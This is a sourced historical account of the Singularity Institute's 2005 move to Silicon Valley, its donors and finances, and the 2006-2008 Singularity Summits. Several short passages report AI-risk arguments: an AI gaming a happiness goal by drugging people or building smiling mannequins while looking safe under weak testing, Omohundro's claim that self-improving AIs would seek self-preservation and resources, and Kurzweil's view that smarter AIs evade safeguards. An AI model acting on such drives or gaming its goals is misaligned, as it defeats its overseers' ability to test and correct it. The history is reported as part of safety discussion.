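# The Singularity Institute's Move from Atlanta to Silicon Valley under Tyler Emerson

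## The institute in Atlanta and its move to California, 2000–2005

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) was a small nonprofit that set out to build an AI smarter than any human and good for humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in Atlanta, Georgia, in 2000. It moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005 under its executive director, Tyler Emerson, and has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since January 2013. In the four years after the move, the institute gained the investor Peter Thiel as a donor, helped start an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and added research and outreach programs. It is hard to tell how much of this came from the new location and how much from the people, partly because Emerson became executive director less than a year before the institute left Atlanta.

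The founders incorporated the institute under Georgia's nonprofit corporation code on July 27, 2000, according to the institute's "About" page, as quoted in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's November 2005 copy of Wikipedia's article on the institute, gives July 22 and leaves out Sabine Atkins as a founder. The institute's own page is the better authority on both points. Brian Atkins was an internet entrepreneur who had met Yudkowsky on the Extropy chat list, an email forum popular with transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology.

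The institute was named after the singularity, which Emerson (2004), in the institute's bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, defined as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence". Routes to it included AI, brain-computer interfaces, genetic engineering, and scanning a brain finely enough to run a copy of it on a computer. The word is an analogy with black holes. Physics breaks down at the center of a black hole, and the institute argued on its website, in a passage that a blogger copied into *The Singularity Institute* (2004), that our picture of the future breaks down in the same way once the future contains minds smarter than ours. The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses the word more loosely, for a period of technological change so fast that it transforms human life.

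Before the institute existed, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed in *The Plan to Singularity* to reach the Singularity with a "seed AI", a program able to improve itself until it was intelligent enough to decide what to do next. The target date was 2010, or preferably 2005. When the institute received its tax exemption in April 2001, Yudkowsky described the institute's long-term purpose in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* as designing, developing and teaching the seed AI that would become the first AI to surpass humans.

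"Friendly AI" was the institute's term for a self-improving AI whose goals stay good for humanity. In June 2001 the institute published a book-length treatment, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, in which Yudkowsky (2001) asked what design would make an AI benevolent and warned that AI psychology need not resemble ours. On this view, an AI would have arrogance, empathy or almost any other trait only if its makers put it there. A month later the institute started work on Flare, a programming language meant for writing a seed AI, but gave it up within a couple of years.

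### Money, and the search for an executive director

The institute depended on very few people. It described itself on its "About" page as "funded solely by individual donors", and for the first two years the Atkinses covered its largest fixed cost, which was supporting Yudkowsky. They paid for his research fellowship of $24,000 a year and let him live rent-free on property they owned. In November 2002 Brian Atkins told supporters that personal financial problems had ended this support. The couple stayed on the board.

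Yudkowsky (2002) described the fellowship's funding the same day in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*. An earlier donor had covered four more months. Replacing both the stipend and the housing would cost about $32,000 a year. Because Yudkowsky was also a director of the institute, its rules allowed only gifts marked for the fellowship to pay for it. If no one came forward, Yudkowsky would live on savings and then look for a job. Yudkowsky wrote that this would be a failure, because the work could not realistically be done part-time.

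The message also gives a fair idea of the kind of donor the institute would look for. Yudkowsky had little hope of the big foundations. He thought their interests were too narrow, their funding cycles too slow, and their committee members too afraid of looking foolish to each other. He saw more promise in a small foundation controlled by one or two founders who could "make fast personal decisions without answering to others". He thought the most likely donor was a rich individual whom someone on the mailing list knew. This plan, which depended heavily on personal acquaintance, predated the move by more than two years.

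The institute had no one whose job was to find such people. On April 30, 2003, Yudkowsky posted an update to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI and related subjects. According to Timelines' summary of the post, the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". Yudkowsky hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book on rationality.

The institute announced Emerson as executive director in March 2004, on March 4 according to its bulletin and March 11 according to the 2005 Wikipedia article. Emerson had already worked with the kind of audience the institute wanted to reach. According to the Wikipedia article, Emerson and the futurist John Smart had organized the first Accelerating Change Conference, held at Stanford University in September 2003. Emerson (2003), in *The World's First Singularity Conference*, had advertised it to SL4's readers with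 a $50 discount. As director, Emerson would handle nonprofit management, marketing, planning and what the bulletin called "relationship fundraising", while Yudkowsky continued to handle research. The larger aim was to build a bigger and more cohesive community with the resources to develop Friendly AI.

### The institute in May 2004

Emerson's first bulletin, sent on May 18, 2004, gives the best picture of the organization before it moved. The institute was very small, and according to the Wikipedia article, Emerson was only its second full-time employee. In April it had made Michael Anissimov, who had volunteered for two years, its part-time advocacy director, a job that involved speaking at conferences and writing for a wider public. In the bulletin Emerson thanked nine volunteers by name, including Anissimov, and singled out Christian Rovner for making progress every week for eight weeks.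 Volunteers met in an online chat room on Sunday evenings. The institute was still trying to raise what it called a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky.

The centerpiece of the institute's plans was a software project to produce the world's first artificial general intelligence, in the form of a Friendly seed AI. In his bulletin, Emerson described the theoretical framework for the AI as "close to completion" but said the theory of Friendliness still needed a great deal of work. The development team had two confirmed members, Yudkowsky and probably Michael Wilson, a British software engineer whom the institute named as an associate researcher two weeks later. Emerson called finding more members "a top priority". He wrote that the small group had chosen AI over alternatives such as brain implants because AI needed fewer resources to get started, a small organization could make more difference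 to it, and it would probably arrive first.

Around the same time, Yudkowsky wrote *Collective Volition*, a new proposal for what a Friendly AI should aim at. The AI would infer from people's actions what they really want, rather than follow a list of values supplied by its makers. The institute never came close to building such a system in these years, and its talk of a nearly finished framework is best read as the optimism of a group that had not yet hired its programmers.

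Outreach was more within its means. 20th Century Fox was due to release *I, Robot* on July 16, 2004. The film was based on Isaac Asimov's stories, in which three laws built into every robot are supposed to keep it from harming people. The institute created a website, "3 Laws Unsafe", arguing that such rules would not work as a design for moral AI. In May it was still asking for volunteers to design the site, write for it and improve its search ranking. The press release, Singularity Institute's *3 Laws Unsafe* (2004), listed planned articles by several authors, weekly polls, a blog and a reading list, and quoted Emerson, who saw the film as a way to interest a wider public in the "perils and promise" of powerful AI. The site went live two days before the film opened, and the popular technology site Slashdot linked to it. This was a good result for an organization with two full-time employees,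 and it did not depend on being in California.

The press release has an Atlanta dateline and the bulletin gives the institute a contact number with an Atlanta area code, but the documents of 2004 otherwise show little sign of Atlanta. The Wikipedia article describes the institute as "primarily existing as an online entity". Emerson's own number in the bulletin had a southwestern Missouri area code, which proves little about where Emerson lived but does not suggest an office in Georgia either. Anissimov seems to have been within reach of San Francisco already, having asked in *Towards Human-level AI* in March 2004 who else on SL4 was going to a lecture at Stanford the next day (Anissimov 2004). The strongest recorded tie to Georgia was the Atkinses' support, which included free housing, presumably near Atlanta, and had ended in 2002.

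The Singularity Institute had links with the Bay Area almost from its founding. In spring 2001 the Foresight Institute, a Palo Alto organization concerned mainly with nanotechnology, held a gathering for its supporters that included a special interest group on the singularity, and Yudkowsky urged the Singularity Institute's followers to attend. He spoke at Foresight's gathering in 2003. When the Singularity Institute formed an advisory board in October 2004, its first two members were Christine Peterson, a Foresight vice president, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

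### The move

Timelines dates the relocation to February 2, 2005, citing the institute's news page. Ruby, in *The SF Bay Area*, an entry in the AI Alignment Forum's wiki, quotes the notice from an archived copy of the same page. According to the notice, the institute "has moved to Silicon Valley" and Emerson and Anissimov are in the Bay Area, "along with SIAI Research Fellow Eliezer Yudkowsky (since February)". Both accounts therefore rely on one document. "Since February" would be odd wording for a notice written on February 2, so the institute may have posted it later in the year or reworded it, in which case February 2 would be the date of the move and not of the announcement.

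The 2005 Wikipedia article, written within months of the move, also dates it to February. It says Emerson moved to Sunnyvale and Yudkowsky to Santa Clara, a neighboring city in Silicon Valley, but it says Anissimov moved to Santa Clara only in August 2005, when the institute hired him full-time. The two accounts are compatible if Anissimov was already living elsewhere in the Bay Area, as the message about the Stanford lecture suggests, or if the notice dates from August or later. February is well supported for Yudkowsky and Emerson, but only the news page gives the exact day.

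The institute's relocation consisted of two people, perhaps three, changing cities. The notice and the accounts that draw on it contain no record of an office, lease, moving budget or board vote, or of who proposed the move. Emerson is the obvious candidate because he had organized a conference at Stanford and taken charge of fundraising, but that is a guess from circumstances. A small trace of the move appears in a press release that Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded the following year in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, which listed Emerson with a San Francisco Peninsula phone number.

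The institute explained in the notice that the move "should enable us to stay in better contact with donors" and should help to "cultivate team members and additional collaborators". The institute depended on gifts from individuals, so it had good reason to be near them, and its bulletin of May 2004 had already made the search for developers a top priority. The Wikipedia article adds that "dozens of SIAI donors and supporters" lived in the area, but it cites no source. Its tone (the institute makes "yet another strong showing" at a conference) suggests that a supporter wrote it, so the number is best taken as the institute's own impression of where its supporters were.

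The stated reasons for the move were hopes, since the notice reports no gift or recruit that had already come from being in California. "Better contact" also implies that the donors were already there. By its own account, the institute went to Silicon Valley to get closer to its existing network, so the move was partly a result of its support in the Bay Area as well as a possible cause of more.

### Whether the mission changed with the address

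The institute was founded to speed up AI, and Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 aimed to reach the singularity as soon as possible. It turned to the dangers of AI several years before it moved to Silicon Valley in 2005, although short histories often date the change to the move.

*Creating Friendly AI* (2001) was already about whether an AI would turn out "safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile". By 2003 Yudkowsky was arguing in public that a plausible-looking goal could kill everyone. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had suggested building AIs that value human happiness, which they would learn to recognize from faces, voices and body language. *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes Yudkowsky's reply that an AI with that goal could satisfy it by drugging people, or by making "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" that looked happy.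 The design would seem to work while the AI was too weak to replace humans, so tests on a weak AI would give no warning. When the argument moved on to politics, the institute asked Hibbard to draft an enforceable regulation for safe AI, and he did, according to his *SIAI critique*. He complained of the institute's contempt for the democratic process, but no one in the exchange treated the danger as a side issue.

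The institute's clearest statement on risk is in its May 2004 bulletin, nine months before the move. Its policy was "to not initiate a project with a major potential for existential risk", meaning a risk to humanity's survival, until someone had proved that the net result would be good for all of humanity. This policy can be discounted somewhat, because the institute had two confirmed developers and no money to pay them, so it gave up nothing by promising to wait. It also still held its older ambition, writing in the same issue that "to accelerate the singularity, one should accelerate the development of Artificial Intelligence", and that protecting the singularity meant working on Friendly AI. Timelines dates Yudkowsky's own change of mind, when he realized that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, to between 2000 and 2003.

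In 2005, the institute arguably brought its existing argument about risk to a wider audience. It gave presentations on AI and existential risk that year at Stanford and two other venues, and Yudkowsky wrote chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an academic volume that Bostrom co-edited.

The tax filings support the same conclusion, though more weakly, since a small charity may copy its mission statement from one year's form to the next. On Form 990, the annual return of a US tax-exempt organization, the institute gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" from 2000 through 2006, with no change when it moved. In 2007 it adopted a longer statement that still put developing AI first, now described as "safe, stable and self-modifying", followed by fostering a research community. The institute did not add the survival of humanity to its stated purpose until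 its return for 2010.

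## Peter Thiel's support and the institute's finances, 2005–2009

One reason the institute gave for moving to California was to stay in touch with its donors, but it had few of them in the spring of 2004. In the May 2004 bulletin, Emerson thanked all nine donors from March and April. Edwin Evans gave $7,000, more than three-quarters of the two months' total. A second donor gave $1,200, and two more gave $200 each. The other five had promised between $10 and $150 a month each, adding up to $280 a month.

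The same bulletin announced a matching challenge, in which one or more large donors promise to give as much as other people do, up to a limit. If the limit is $10,000 and other people give $6,000, the charity receives $12,000. Small donors like the idea that each dollar they give brings in another, although this is true only if the large donor would otherwise have kept the money.

The limit in 2004 was $10,000, and Emerson still had to find the large donors. Jason Joachim, who was already giving $150 a month, had pledged the first $2,000. Once others had pledged the rest, the drive would run for 90 days, and all the money would go toward Yudkowsky's subsistence salary. Even if it fully succeeded, the drive would have raised less than the $24,000 a year the Atkinses had once paid him.

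The drive seems to have done much better than planned. It ran from July to October 2004 and raised $35,000, according to *Singularity Institute* (2011), a blog's copy of the Wikipedia article on the institute. This source is weak and does not make clear whether the total includes the matching money. If the figure is right, the institute raised slightly more than the $32,000 a year that Yudkowsky had asked for in 2002. Emerson had been in the job for about seven months, and the institute had not yet moved.

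### The two Thiel challenges

Peter Thiel co-founded the online payment company PayPal, invested early in Facebook and ran a hedge fund, Clarium Capital. On December 20, 2005, ten months after the move, the institute opened a drive called the Singularity Challenge, in which Thiel would match donations up to $100,000. Timelines says the drive closed on February 19, 2006, and that other donors gave enough to use the full match. The drive therefore brought in $200,000, the total given in the 2011 Wikipedia copy. The institute said it would spend the money on more full-time staff, a second full-time research fellow and the first Singularity Summit.

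The institute would have needed almost 30 years to collect $100,000 at the rate of the monthly pledges in the 2004 bulletin. Donors other than Thiel gave $100,000 in two months, while the whole 2004 drive had raised $35,000 in about three. Probably Thiel's offer attracted donors and Emerson had also spent the year between the drives finding them. Neither account of the drive names the donors, so it is hard to say how many were new or how many lived in California.

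The institute also had a legal reason to want these other donors. To count as a public charity, a US nonprofit ordinarily has to get about a third of its support from the public, and one person's gifts count toward that share only up to 2 percent of total support. An organization with one very rich supporter therefore needs many smaller ones, and a matching drive can bring in gifts from both.

Thiel joined the institute's advisory board on February 13, 2006, six days before the drive ended. The role carried more prestige than power. *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, an April 2006 post on Fight Aging!, a blog about extending healthy life, said Thiel's name would count for a lot with other wealthy people because they trusted his sense of where technology was going.

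The second challenge was larger, and its terms are less clear. On May 10, 2007, Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"*, a short item on a popular blog, relayed news from a reader called Tyler, presumably Emerson, of a $400,000 challenge "backed by" Thiel to pay for long-term research on safe self-improving systems. Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007) quotes the announcement itself, which thanked "our matching fund donors", in the plural, and included a statement from a donor who had pledged $200,000, with another $50,000 to follow if half the challenge was matched within 45 days. The blog does not name this donor but describes Thiel as the challenge's funder, so the pledge was almost certainly his.

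Later claims that Thiel put up half of the 2007 match probably come from this pledge. The institute may have been counting both sides of the match, as in the $200,000 total for the first drive, with Thiel giving $200,000 and the public another $200,000. Or the matching money alone may have been $400,000, half from Thiel and half from other large donors. The thanks to several matching donors favor the second reading.

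The institute's tax returns record only $125,000 from Thiel in 2007. This is consistent with the pledge, since a matching pledge sets a maximum and the donor owes only as much as other people give. Thiel may also have paid part of it in a later year. The $200,000 should therefore not be counted as a gift. Both blog posts date from the launch, so they don't show whether the challenge reached its target. Two other people, Robert Zahra and Brian Cartmell, gave $123,000 and $75,000 that year. Their combined $198,000 is very close to the other half of $400,000. They may have been the other matching donors, or donors whose gifts Thiel matched.

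### How the institute won Thiel

In its April 2006 post, Fight Aging! credited Emerson with turning the institute from a "force-of-will personal venture" into a professional advocacy group, "culminating in acquiring Peter Thiel as an advisor and patron". The blogger wanted the longevity movement to learn from the institute's methods, and so had a reason to attribute its success to good management.

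Emerson wrote in to correct this. He said that Thiel had become involved partly because he was impressed by the institute's vision and objectives, "and especially by Yudkowsky's work", and that it was not accurate to suggest that Emerson was solely responsible. This is the best available evidence on the point, because Emerson knew what had happened, was writing within months of it, and was turning down credit. However, an executive director has reasons to praise the research in public, and Emerson denied only that he was solely responsible. Most likely, Yudkowsky's ideas interested Thiel, and Emerson turned that interest into a fundraising drive with a deadline.

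Thiel was very nearly the donor Yudkowsky had hoped for in 2002. He explained his support in September 2007 in *'Technology Is at the Center'*, an interview with the science journalist Ronald Bailey for Reason, where he called the institute "a group of really smart people working on an important problem". As a philanthropist, he looked for worthwhile causes that no market would pay for because the benefits were spread across all of humanity and might be 20, 30 or 40 years away. He said companies could not wait that long, and governments and universities avoided work that was too unconventional.

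Thiel did not share all of the institute's views. He declined to put a probability on the singularity, and thought it might come from biotechnology or nanotechnology as easily as from AI. When Bailey asked about computer scientist Bill Joy's proposal to give up the most dangerous technologies, Thiel answered that people with worse motives would then develop them, and that the best course was to "just hit the accelerator really hard". The institute's own policy, by contrast, was to hold off on dangerous projects until someone had proved that they would do good.

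The institute's website was less consistent. In the comments under the April 2006 post, a reader named Kip Werking quoted a page from the site that gave the institute's purpose as accelerating "the arrival of the Singularity in order to hasten its human benefits". Emerson conceded that some of the site was four or five years out of date. Thiel could have found support there for his own view, whatever the staff believed by then.

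It is less clear how much the move had to do with any of this. Thiel lived in San Francisco and gave a party at home for about 100 people on the eve of the 2007 Summit. Fight Aging! wrote in 2007 that the institute and the Methuselah Foundation, a charity for anti-aging research, shared major donors and volunteers and did much of their fundraising in the same places. Thiel was one of these donors, and a much bigger one to Methuselah. In 2006 he had pledged it a $3.5 million matching grant, 35 times the limit of his first match for the institute. The institute had moved close to a small group of people who gave to causes like its own, and it received some of their money.

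But the institute already had ties to that circle before it moved, through the Foresight Institute and Emerson's conference at Stanford, and Yudkowsky's work was available online. In his message to the blogger, Emerson did not say when, where or through whom Thiel first came across the institute. The first challenge came ten months after the move, which is consistent with living nearby having helped, but also with an introduction through people the institute already knew. Being close probably did more to turn Thiel's interest into a large gift than to create that interest.

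### Income and pay in the tax returns

*SIAI—An Examination* (Reinhart 2011) is the fullest account of the institute's money in these years. Brandon Reinhart, a prospective donor with no tie to the institute, went through its tax returns for 2002 to 2009 and posted the results on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky had started. His figures are more useful than his praise, because he ended up persuaded that he should give the institute money and told readers so.

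Reinhart found that donations rose noticeably from 2006 and attributed this to new large donors. The institute also stepped up its fundraising that year, so some of the rise may have come from asking more people. In 2007, Thiel, Zahra and Cartmell gave a total of $323,000, most of the institute's donations that year. Thiel gave under 40 percent of that total, and Zahra gave only $2,000 less than he did. The evidence for Thiel's 2006 gift is a little weaker, because Reinhart learned of it from the institute rather than from a return.

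Reinhart also found two errors in the returns. The closing balance for 2004 is about $5 too low. (Reinhart gives the difference as $4.86, but the two balances he cites are $4.65 apart.) The larger error affects the institute's first year in California. Its 2006 return starts with a balance of $95,105, but based on the 2005 return, it should have been $165,284. The gap of $70,179 is close to the $72,000 the institute had estimated for its program work in 2005, so Reinhart concluded that the institute had left most of that spending out of its totals. No money was missing, and the later returns add up.

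Even with the lower balance, the institute did well in 2005. It started the year with about $32,450 and ended with $95,105, so it took in roughly $63,000 more than it spent. Thiel's challenge opened only on December 20. Some of the surplus may have come in the last days of the year, when many Americans give to charity, but the institute was probably already raising more than before. For 2005 it also switched from the short version of Form 990, meant for smaller organizations, to the full one. This is a weaker sign of growth, since small charities may choose to file the full form and the institute returned to the short one for 2008.

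Officers' pay and donations both jumped in 2006. Part of the jump in pay came from a change in bookkeeping. Through 2005 the institute had paid Yudkowsky with research grants. According to its returns, these grants used no public funds because he was also an officer. From 2006 it reported all officers' pay as salary, so his pay moved from the grants category to compensation. Reinhart did not calculate how much of the increase this explains. Total officers' pay then fell steadily while donations kept growing, which Reinhart took as a sign of careful management. Yudkowsky's salary, however, rose by 20 percent in 2008.

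The return for 2009 shows Yudkowsky earning $95,000. He explained in a comment on the post that the payroll company had paid his January 2010 salary a month early, and that his pay had been roughly constant since 2008. Spread over thirteen months, $95,000 works out to about $88,000 a year, nearly three times what he had asked for in 2002.

Some of the difference went toward the cost of living in the Bay Area. Another commenter said that programmer friends who had moved to San Francisco warned against taking a job there for less than $90,000, "as it will feel like subsistence". Reinhart's first suggestion to the institute was to consider "relocating to a cheaper part of the planet", where researchers on modest pay could live better. The move had brought the institute closer to its donors but made each researcher more expensive to keep, and any estimate of its benefit has to subtract that expense.

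2008 was the only year in which the institute spent more than it took in, and Reinhart thought it was using up a surplus from 2007. It never built up much of a reserve. The page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* in ProPublica's database of tax returns has extracted totals only from 2010 onward. That year the institute received $756,002 in contributions, spent $644,669 and finished with net assets of $439,831. Working back from its surplus for the year, it had started 2010 with about $170,000, after losing money to a theft in 2009. That would have covered about three months of spending at the 2010 rate. The large gifts had paid for a bigger organization, and the institute had to raise the money to run it every year.

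### A few large donors, before and after

Reinhart had expected many people to support the institute with small gifts, and was surprised by how much it relied on a few donors. He recommended a broader base, since losing one or two of them would force the institute to cut back. The problem was an old one, as the institute had relied on the Atkinses until 2002 and depended on Evans to about the same degree in the spring of 2004.

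The institute received much larger gifts in California. The largest known donation in the 2004 bulletin was $7,000, and three years later the institute had three donors who gave at least ten times as much. This made it possible to hire staff and run programs that the earlier gifts could not have paid for. The institute was also safer in one respect in 2007 than it had been in Atlanta, because if Thiel had given nothing that year, it might still have had $198,000 from Zahra and Cartmell, provided that they were not giving because of the match.

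Some of the later money came from a donor who had supported the institute before the move. MIRI's *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* (2011) announced that another matching drive had raised $250,000 for the institute's work in 2011. Two donors had agreed to match the other gifts and gave half of the total: Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Edwin Evans, who had given the $7,000 in 2004.

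## The Singularity Summit and the new programs, 2006–2008

The institute had said it would spend part of the money from its first Thiel challenge on a conference. The Singularity Summit at Stanford was held on May 13, 2006, in the university's Memorial Auditorium, and admission was free. Yudkowsky forwarded the press release to SL4 a month earlier and told readers to reserve quickly because seats seemed to be going fast.

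According to the release, Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, a degree program about the relationship between people and computers, hosted the summit. The institute was one of six co-sponsors. The others were Thiel's hedge fund Clarium Capital, Kurzweil's website KurzweilAI.net, the biotechnology company United Therapeutics, a design studio called MINE, and the Stanford Transhumanist Association, which two freshmen had founded in 2004. Thiel and Emerson moderated.

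Kurzweil gave the keynote, and his question was whether the singularity would have a "soft" (gradual) or "hard" (rapid) takeoff, and how humans would stay in control. The release also listed questions for most of the other speakers. Bostrom would ask whether superintelligence could reduce existential risks, such as a war fought with advanced nanotechnology. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, would ask how likely it was that a network of "superminds" would eclipse or absorb humanity within a few decades. Sebastian Thrun, the head of Stanford's AI laboratory, would compare current AI with human skills. His team's driverless car had just won a $2 million race. Yudkowsky would ask how to shape the "intelligence explosion", in which an AI keeps improving itself, for humanity's benefit. The writer Bill McKibben, who opposed most of these technologies, spoke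 from Maine through a life-size 3D display.

Sources disagree on how many people came. Kurzweil's publicist, quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford*, wrote of "1,800+ seats filled" and another 1,000 people on the waiting list. The 2011 copy of the Wikipedia article *Singularity Institute* gives 1,300. The publicist's number is suspiciously close to the capacity of the hall, which an online event listing, *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (michaelroyames, 2006), put at around 1,800 seats, so it may be a count of reservations. Reservations were free, so some people probably didn't come, and 1,300 is a reasonable guess for attendance. Even that was a large audience for an organization that had thanked nine donors in its bulletin two years before.

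The San Francisco Chronicle ran a preview the day before the summit, and the Center for Genetics and Society reposted the article's opening. Yudkowsky told the paper that the outcome could be "very, very good" or "very, very bad", depending on whether people got it right. Bloggers covered the event heavily, many of them live, while Fight Aging! complained that the mainstream press was slow to report on it. One of the bloggers it quoted noticed that the loudest applause went to the speakers with "the most reactionary views", so not everyone in the audience was a believer.

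### Objections to the first program

Hibbard (2006), in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, complained three days before the event that no speaker would argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. He went through the likely candidates. Bostrom had written about regulating nanotechnology and biotechnology but not, as far as Hibbard knew, AI. Kurzweil favored regulating those two fields but doubted it could work for AI. Yudkowsky had only contempt for regulation, and McKibben wanted to ban the technologies altogether, which Hibbard thought wrong and politically impossible. He suggested the sociologist James Hughes as the obvious person to make the case. Someone replied that he could submit questions to the Summit, and he sent two messages.

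Hibbard's complaint was fair, but Hughes filled the gap by speaking at the next Summit. He suggested treating dangerous AIs like nuclear weapons and perhaps allowing only governments to own them. It is unknown whether Hibbard influenced the invitation.

People who followed the Summit had other complaints. *Is the singularity near?* (2006), a blog post by an audience member, praised Hofstadter for asking for more rigorous discussion but found little "science" in the ideas presented. The blogger thought the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler looked bored and noted that he did not return after lunch. LaBlogga (2006), in *Seminal Singularity and AGI events*, wrote that the speakers thought in isolation, had no common vocabulary and preferred theory to action. LaBlogga proposed "a marketing, outreach and policy organization" for the singularity, perhaps like the Foresight Institute.

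The institute already thought of itself as something close to that. If an interested blogger could write about the Summit without noticing, the event had probably done more to publicize Kurzweil and the idea of the singularity than the institute itself.

### Who started the Summit

Before the summit, Fight Aging! called the institute the event's "principal driving force". Emerson replied that this was only partially accurate, because "this isn't an SIAI event". He said it was a Stanford event that the Symbolic Systems Program was organizing and the institute was co-sponsoring.

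Emerson described the summit differently a year later. In *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, Emerson (2007) named the institute as the organizer and himself as chair, and said that the need for wider discussion of AI "is why I have created the summit". The 2008 press release, which Fox (2008) forwarded to SL4 in *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration*, listed Emerson as curator and one of three founders. The version on MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page does not include him.

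| Date | Source | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|---|
| April 2006 | Emerson, in Fight Aging! | Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, with the institute as a co-sponsor |
| May 2006 | Kurzweil's publicist, in Fight Aging! | Emerson, "in conjunction with Kurzweil" |
| August 2007 | Emerson | Emerson |
| September 2008 | Press release, in Fox | Emerson, Kurzweil and Thiel |
| 2011 | Reinhart | The institute, in cooperation with Kurzweil and Thiel |
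| 2013 or later | MIRI | MIRI, Kurzweil and Thiel |

Most of these versions are compatible. Stanford was the official host and provided the hall, Emerson did much of the organizing, Kurzweil was the main attraction, and Thiel helped to pay. In his 2006 denial, Emerson was correct about who the host was but understated his own work. The publicist, who had worked on the event with him, wrote that he "led this effort", and the institute had been raising money for the Summit since December 2005. He also had a reason to play down the institute's part, since a university's conference looks more neutral than an advocacy group's. By 2008 he had the opposite incentive, because the release came from his own organization and listed him as the contact.

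Documents from the time show Yudkowsky as a speaker at the Summit who also helped publicize it. They do not support some recent accounts that list him as a founder in Emerson's place.

### San Francisco, 2007

The second Summit was held on September 8 and 9 at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco. Tickets cost $50 and included two lunches and a reception. Emerson told SL4 that such an event would normally cost hundreds of dollars and that the institute wanted a low price to attract a large audience. Only the first Summit was free, although Reinhart later wrote that the Summit was free until 2008. His own finding from the tax returns, that the institute first reported income from events in 2007, also suggests the earlier date.

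About 600 people attended the 2007 Summit, according to *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey 2007), a report for Reason. The institute reported a cost of $101,577 in its tax return. Even if all 600 had paid full price, tickets would have brought in $30,000, less than a third of the cost. Sponsors may have covered some of the rest, but donors probably paid for a good part of it. Reinhart judged that the Summit "doesn't really impact the SIAI budget". That may be true of later years, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2007 cost, which was nearly as large as Thiel's whole gift that year.

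The announced theme was "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity", and the program was closer to the institute's concerns than the first one. Yudkowsky gave two talks, one of them on Friendly AI. In the other, he distinguished three ideas that people were calling the singularity: Kurzweil's accelerating progress, the unpredictable future that the institute's website had compared to a black hole, and the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky said the three ideas support each other but none implies or requires the others.

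Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, disputed the first idea. He said that world economic output had grown at a fairly steady 1.6 percent a year over the past century, and that life expectancy was not rising any faster either. Kurzweil, who took part by video link, answered that his forecasts were mainly about information technology, and that output figures do not reflect how much better products have become.

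The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the talk most directly about safety. He argued that a self-improving AI would behave like a perfectly rational economic agent and therefore have four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. He said the drive to acquire resources could make it a dangerous competitor to humans even if nobody intended it. He proposed teaching AIs the best human values. Peter Voss, who ran an AI company, was far more optimistic and expected AI "quite likely in less than five years".

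Bailey left hoping the institute would build a friendly AI before anyone built an unfriendly one. He had interviewed Thiel sympathetically around the same time, so he was not hard to persuade. But this was the kind of coverage Emerson wanted.

### San Jose, 2008

The third Summit went back to a single day, October 25, 2008, in the Montgomery Theater in San Jose. The Daily Grail's *Singularity Summit 2008* reports that it sold out with 500 people. Attendance had therefore fallen every year, though the price explains much of the first drop and the theater's size limited the 2008 audience.

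The speakers were better known in business and technology than earlier speakers had been. They included Intel's chief technology officer Justin Rattner, the robotics researcher Cynthia Breazeal, the investor Esther Dyson and Vernor Vinge, the novelist and computer scientist whose 1993 paper had popularized the singularity. The event had fifteen partners, up from six co-sponsors, including Cartmell Holdings, presumably the donor Brian Cartmell's company. It also now had a proper team. Modha (2008), an IBM researcher who spoke there, called the event "beautifully organized" in the note *Singularity Summit 2008* and thanked Emerson, Susan Fonseca-Klein, Bruce Klein, Jonas Lamis and several volunteers.

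Much of the program had little to do with Friendly AI. Rattner talked about sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a computer chip about every two years. Dyson talked about personal genomics. Peter Diamandis of the X Prize Foundation described his prizes and announced Singularity University, a new school he was founding with Kurzweil. The press release had promised Yudkowsky, Thiel and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, but none of them appears in MIRI's list of the 2008 talks. If the list is complete, the institute's only speaker that day was Ben Goertzel, who talked about an open-source AI project. The summit attracted prominent people partly because the institute let them talk about whatever they liked.

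Reactions were mixed. *The singularity will go mainstream* (2008), by an attendee, predicted that people would soon be unable to dismiss the idea as irrelevant or implausible. The Daily Grail was also fascinated, but worried that the singularity had a "rapture-like religious effect" on some people. It reprinted a summary from Singularity Hub in which another attendee called the day's demonstrations of emotion and social behavior in computers "downright pitiful".

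### Kurzweil's part

The institute had begun working with Kurzweil before the first Summit. In August 2005, *Ray Kurzweil's The Singularity Is Near* (Emerson 2005) offered an advance signed copy of Kurzweil's book to anyone who gave the institute $200. Kurzweil would add $200 for each of the first five donors, up to $1,000 in total. The connection with a bestselling author a month before his book came out mattered more than the money. Kurzweil then spoke at all three Summits, and his website covered the institute's news.

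This partnership owed little to the move. Kurzweil lived near Boston and took part by video in the 2007 Summit, which was held in the institute's new home region. He also disagreed with the institute about the central problem. Hibbard quotes Kurzweil's statement in *The Singularity Is Near* that "there is no purely technical strategy that is workable in this area", because a greater intelligence will always get around measures devised by a lesser one. The institute meant Friendly AI to be such a strategy. The 2006 press release used both meanings of "singularity", a paragraph apart, without reconciling them.

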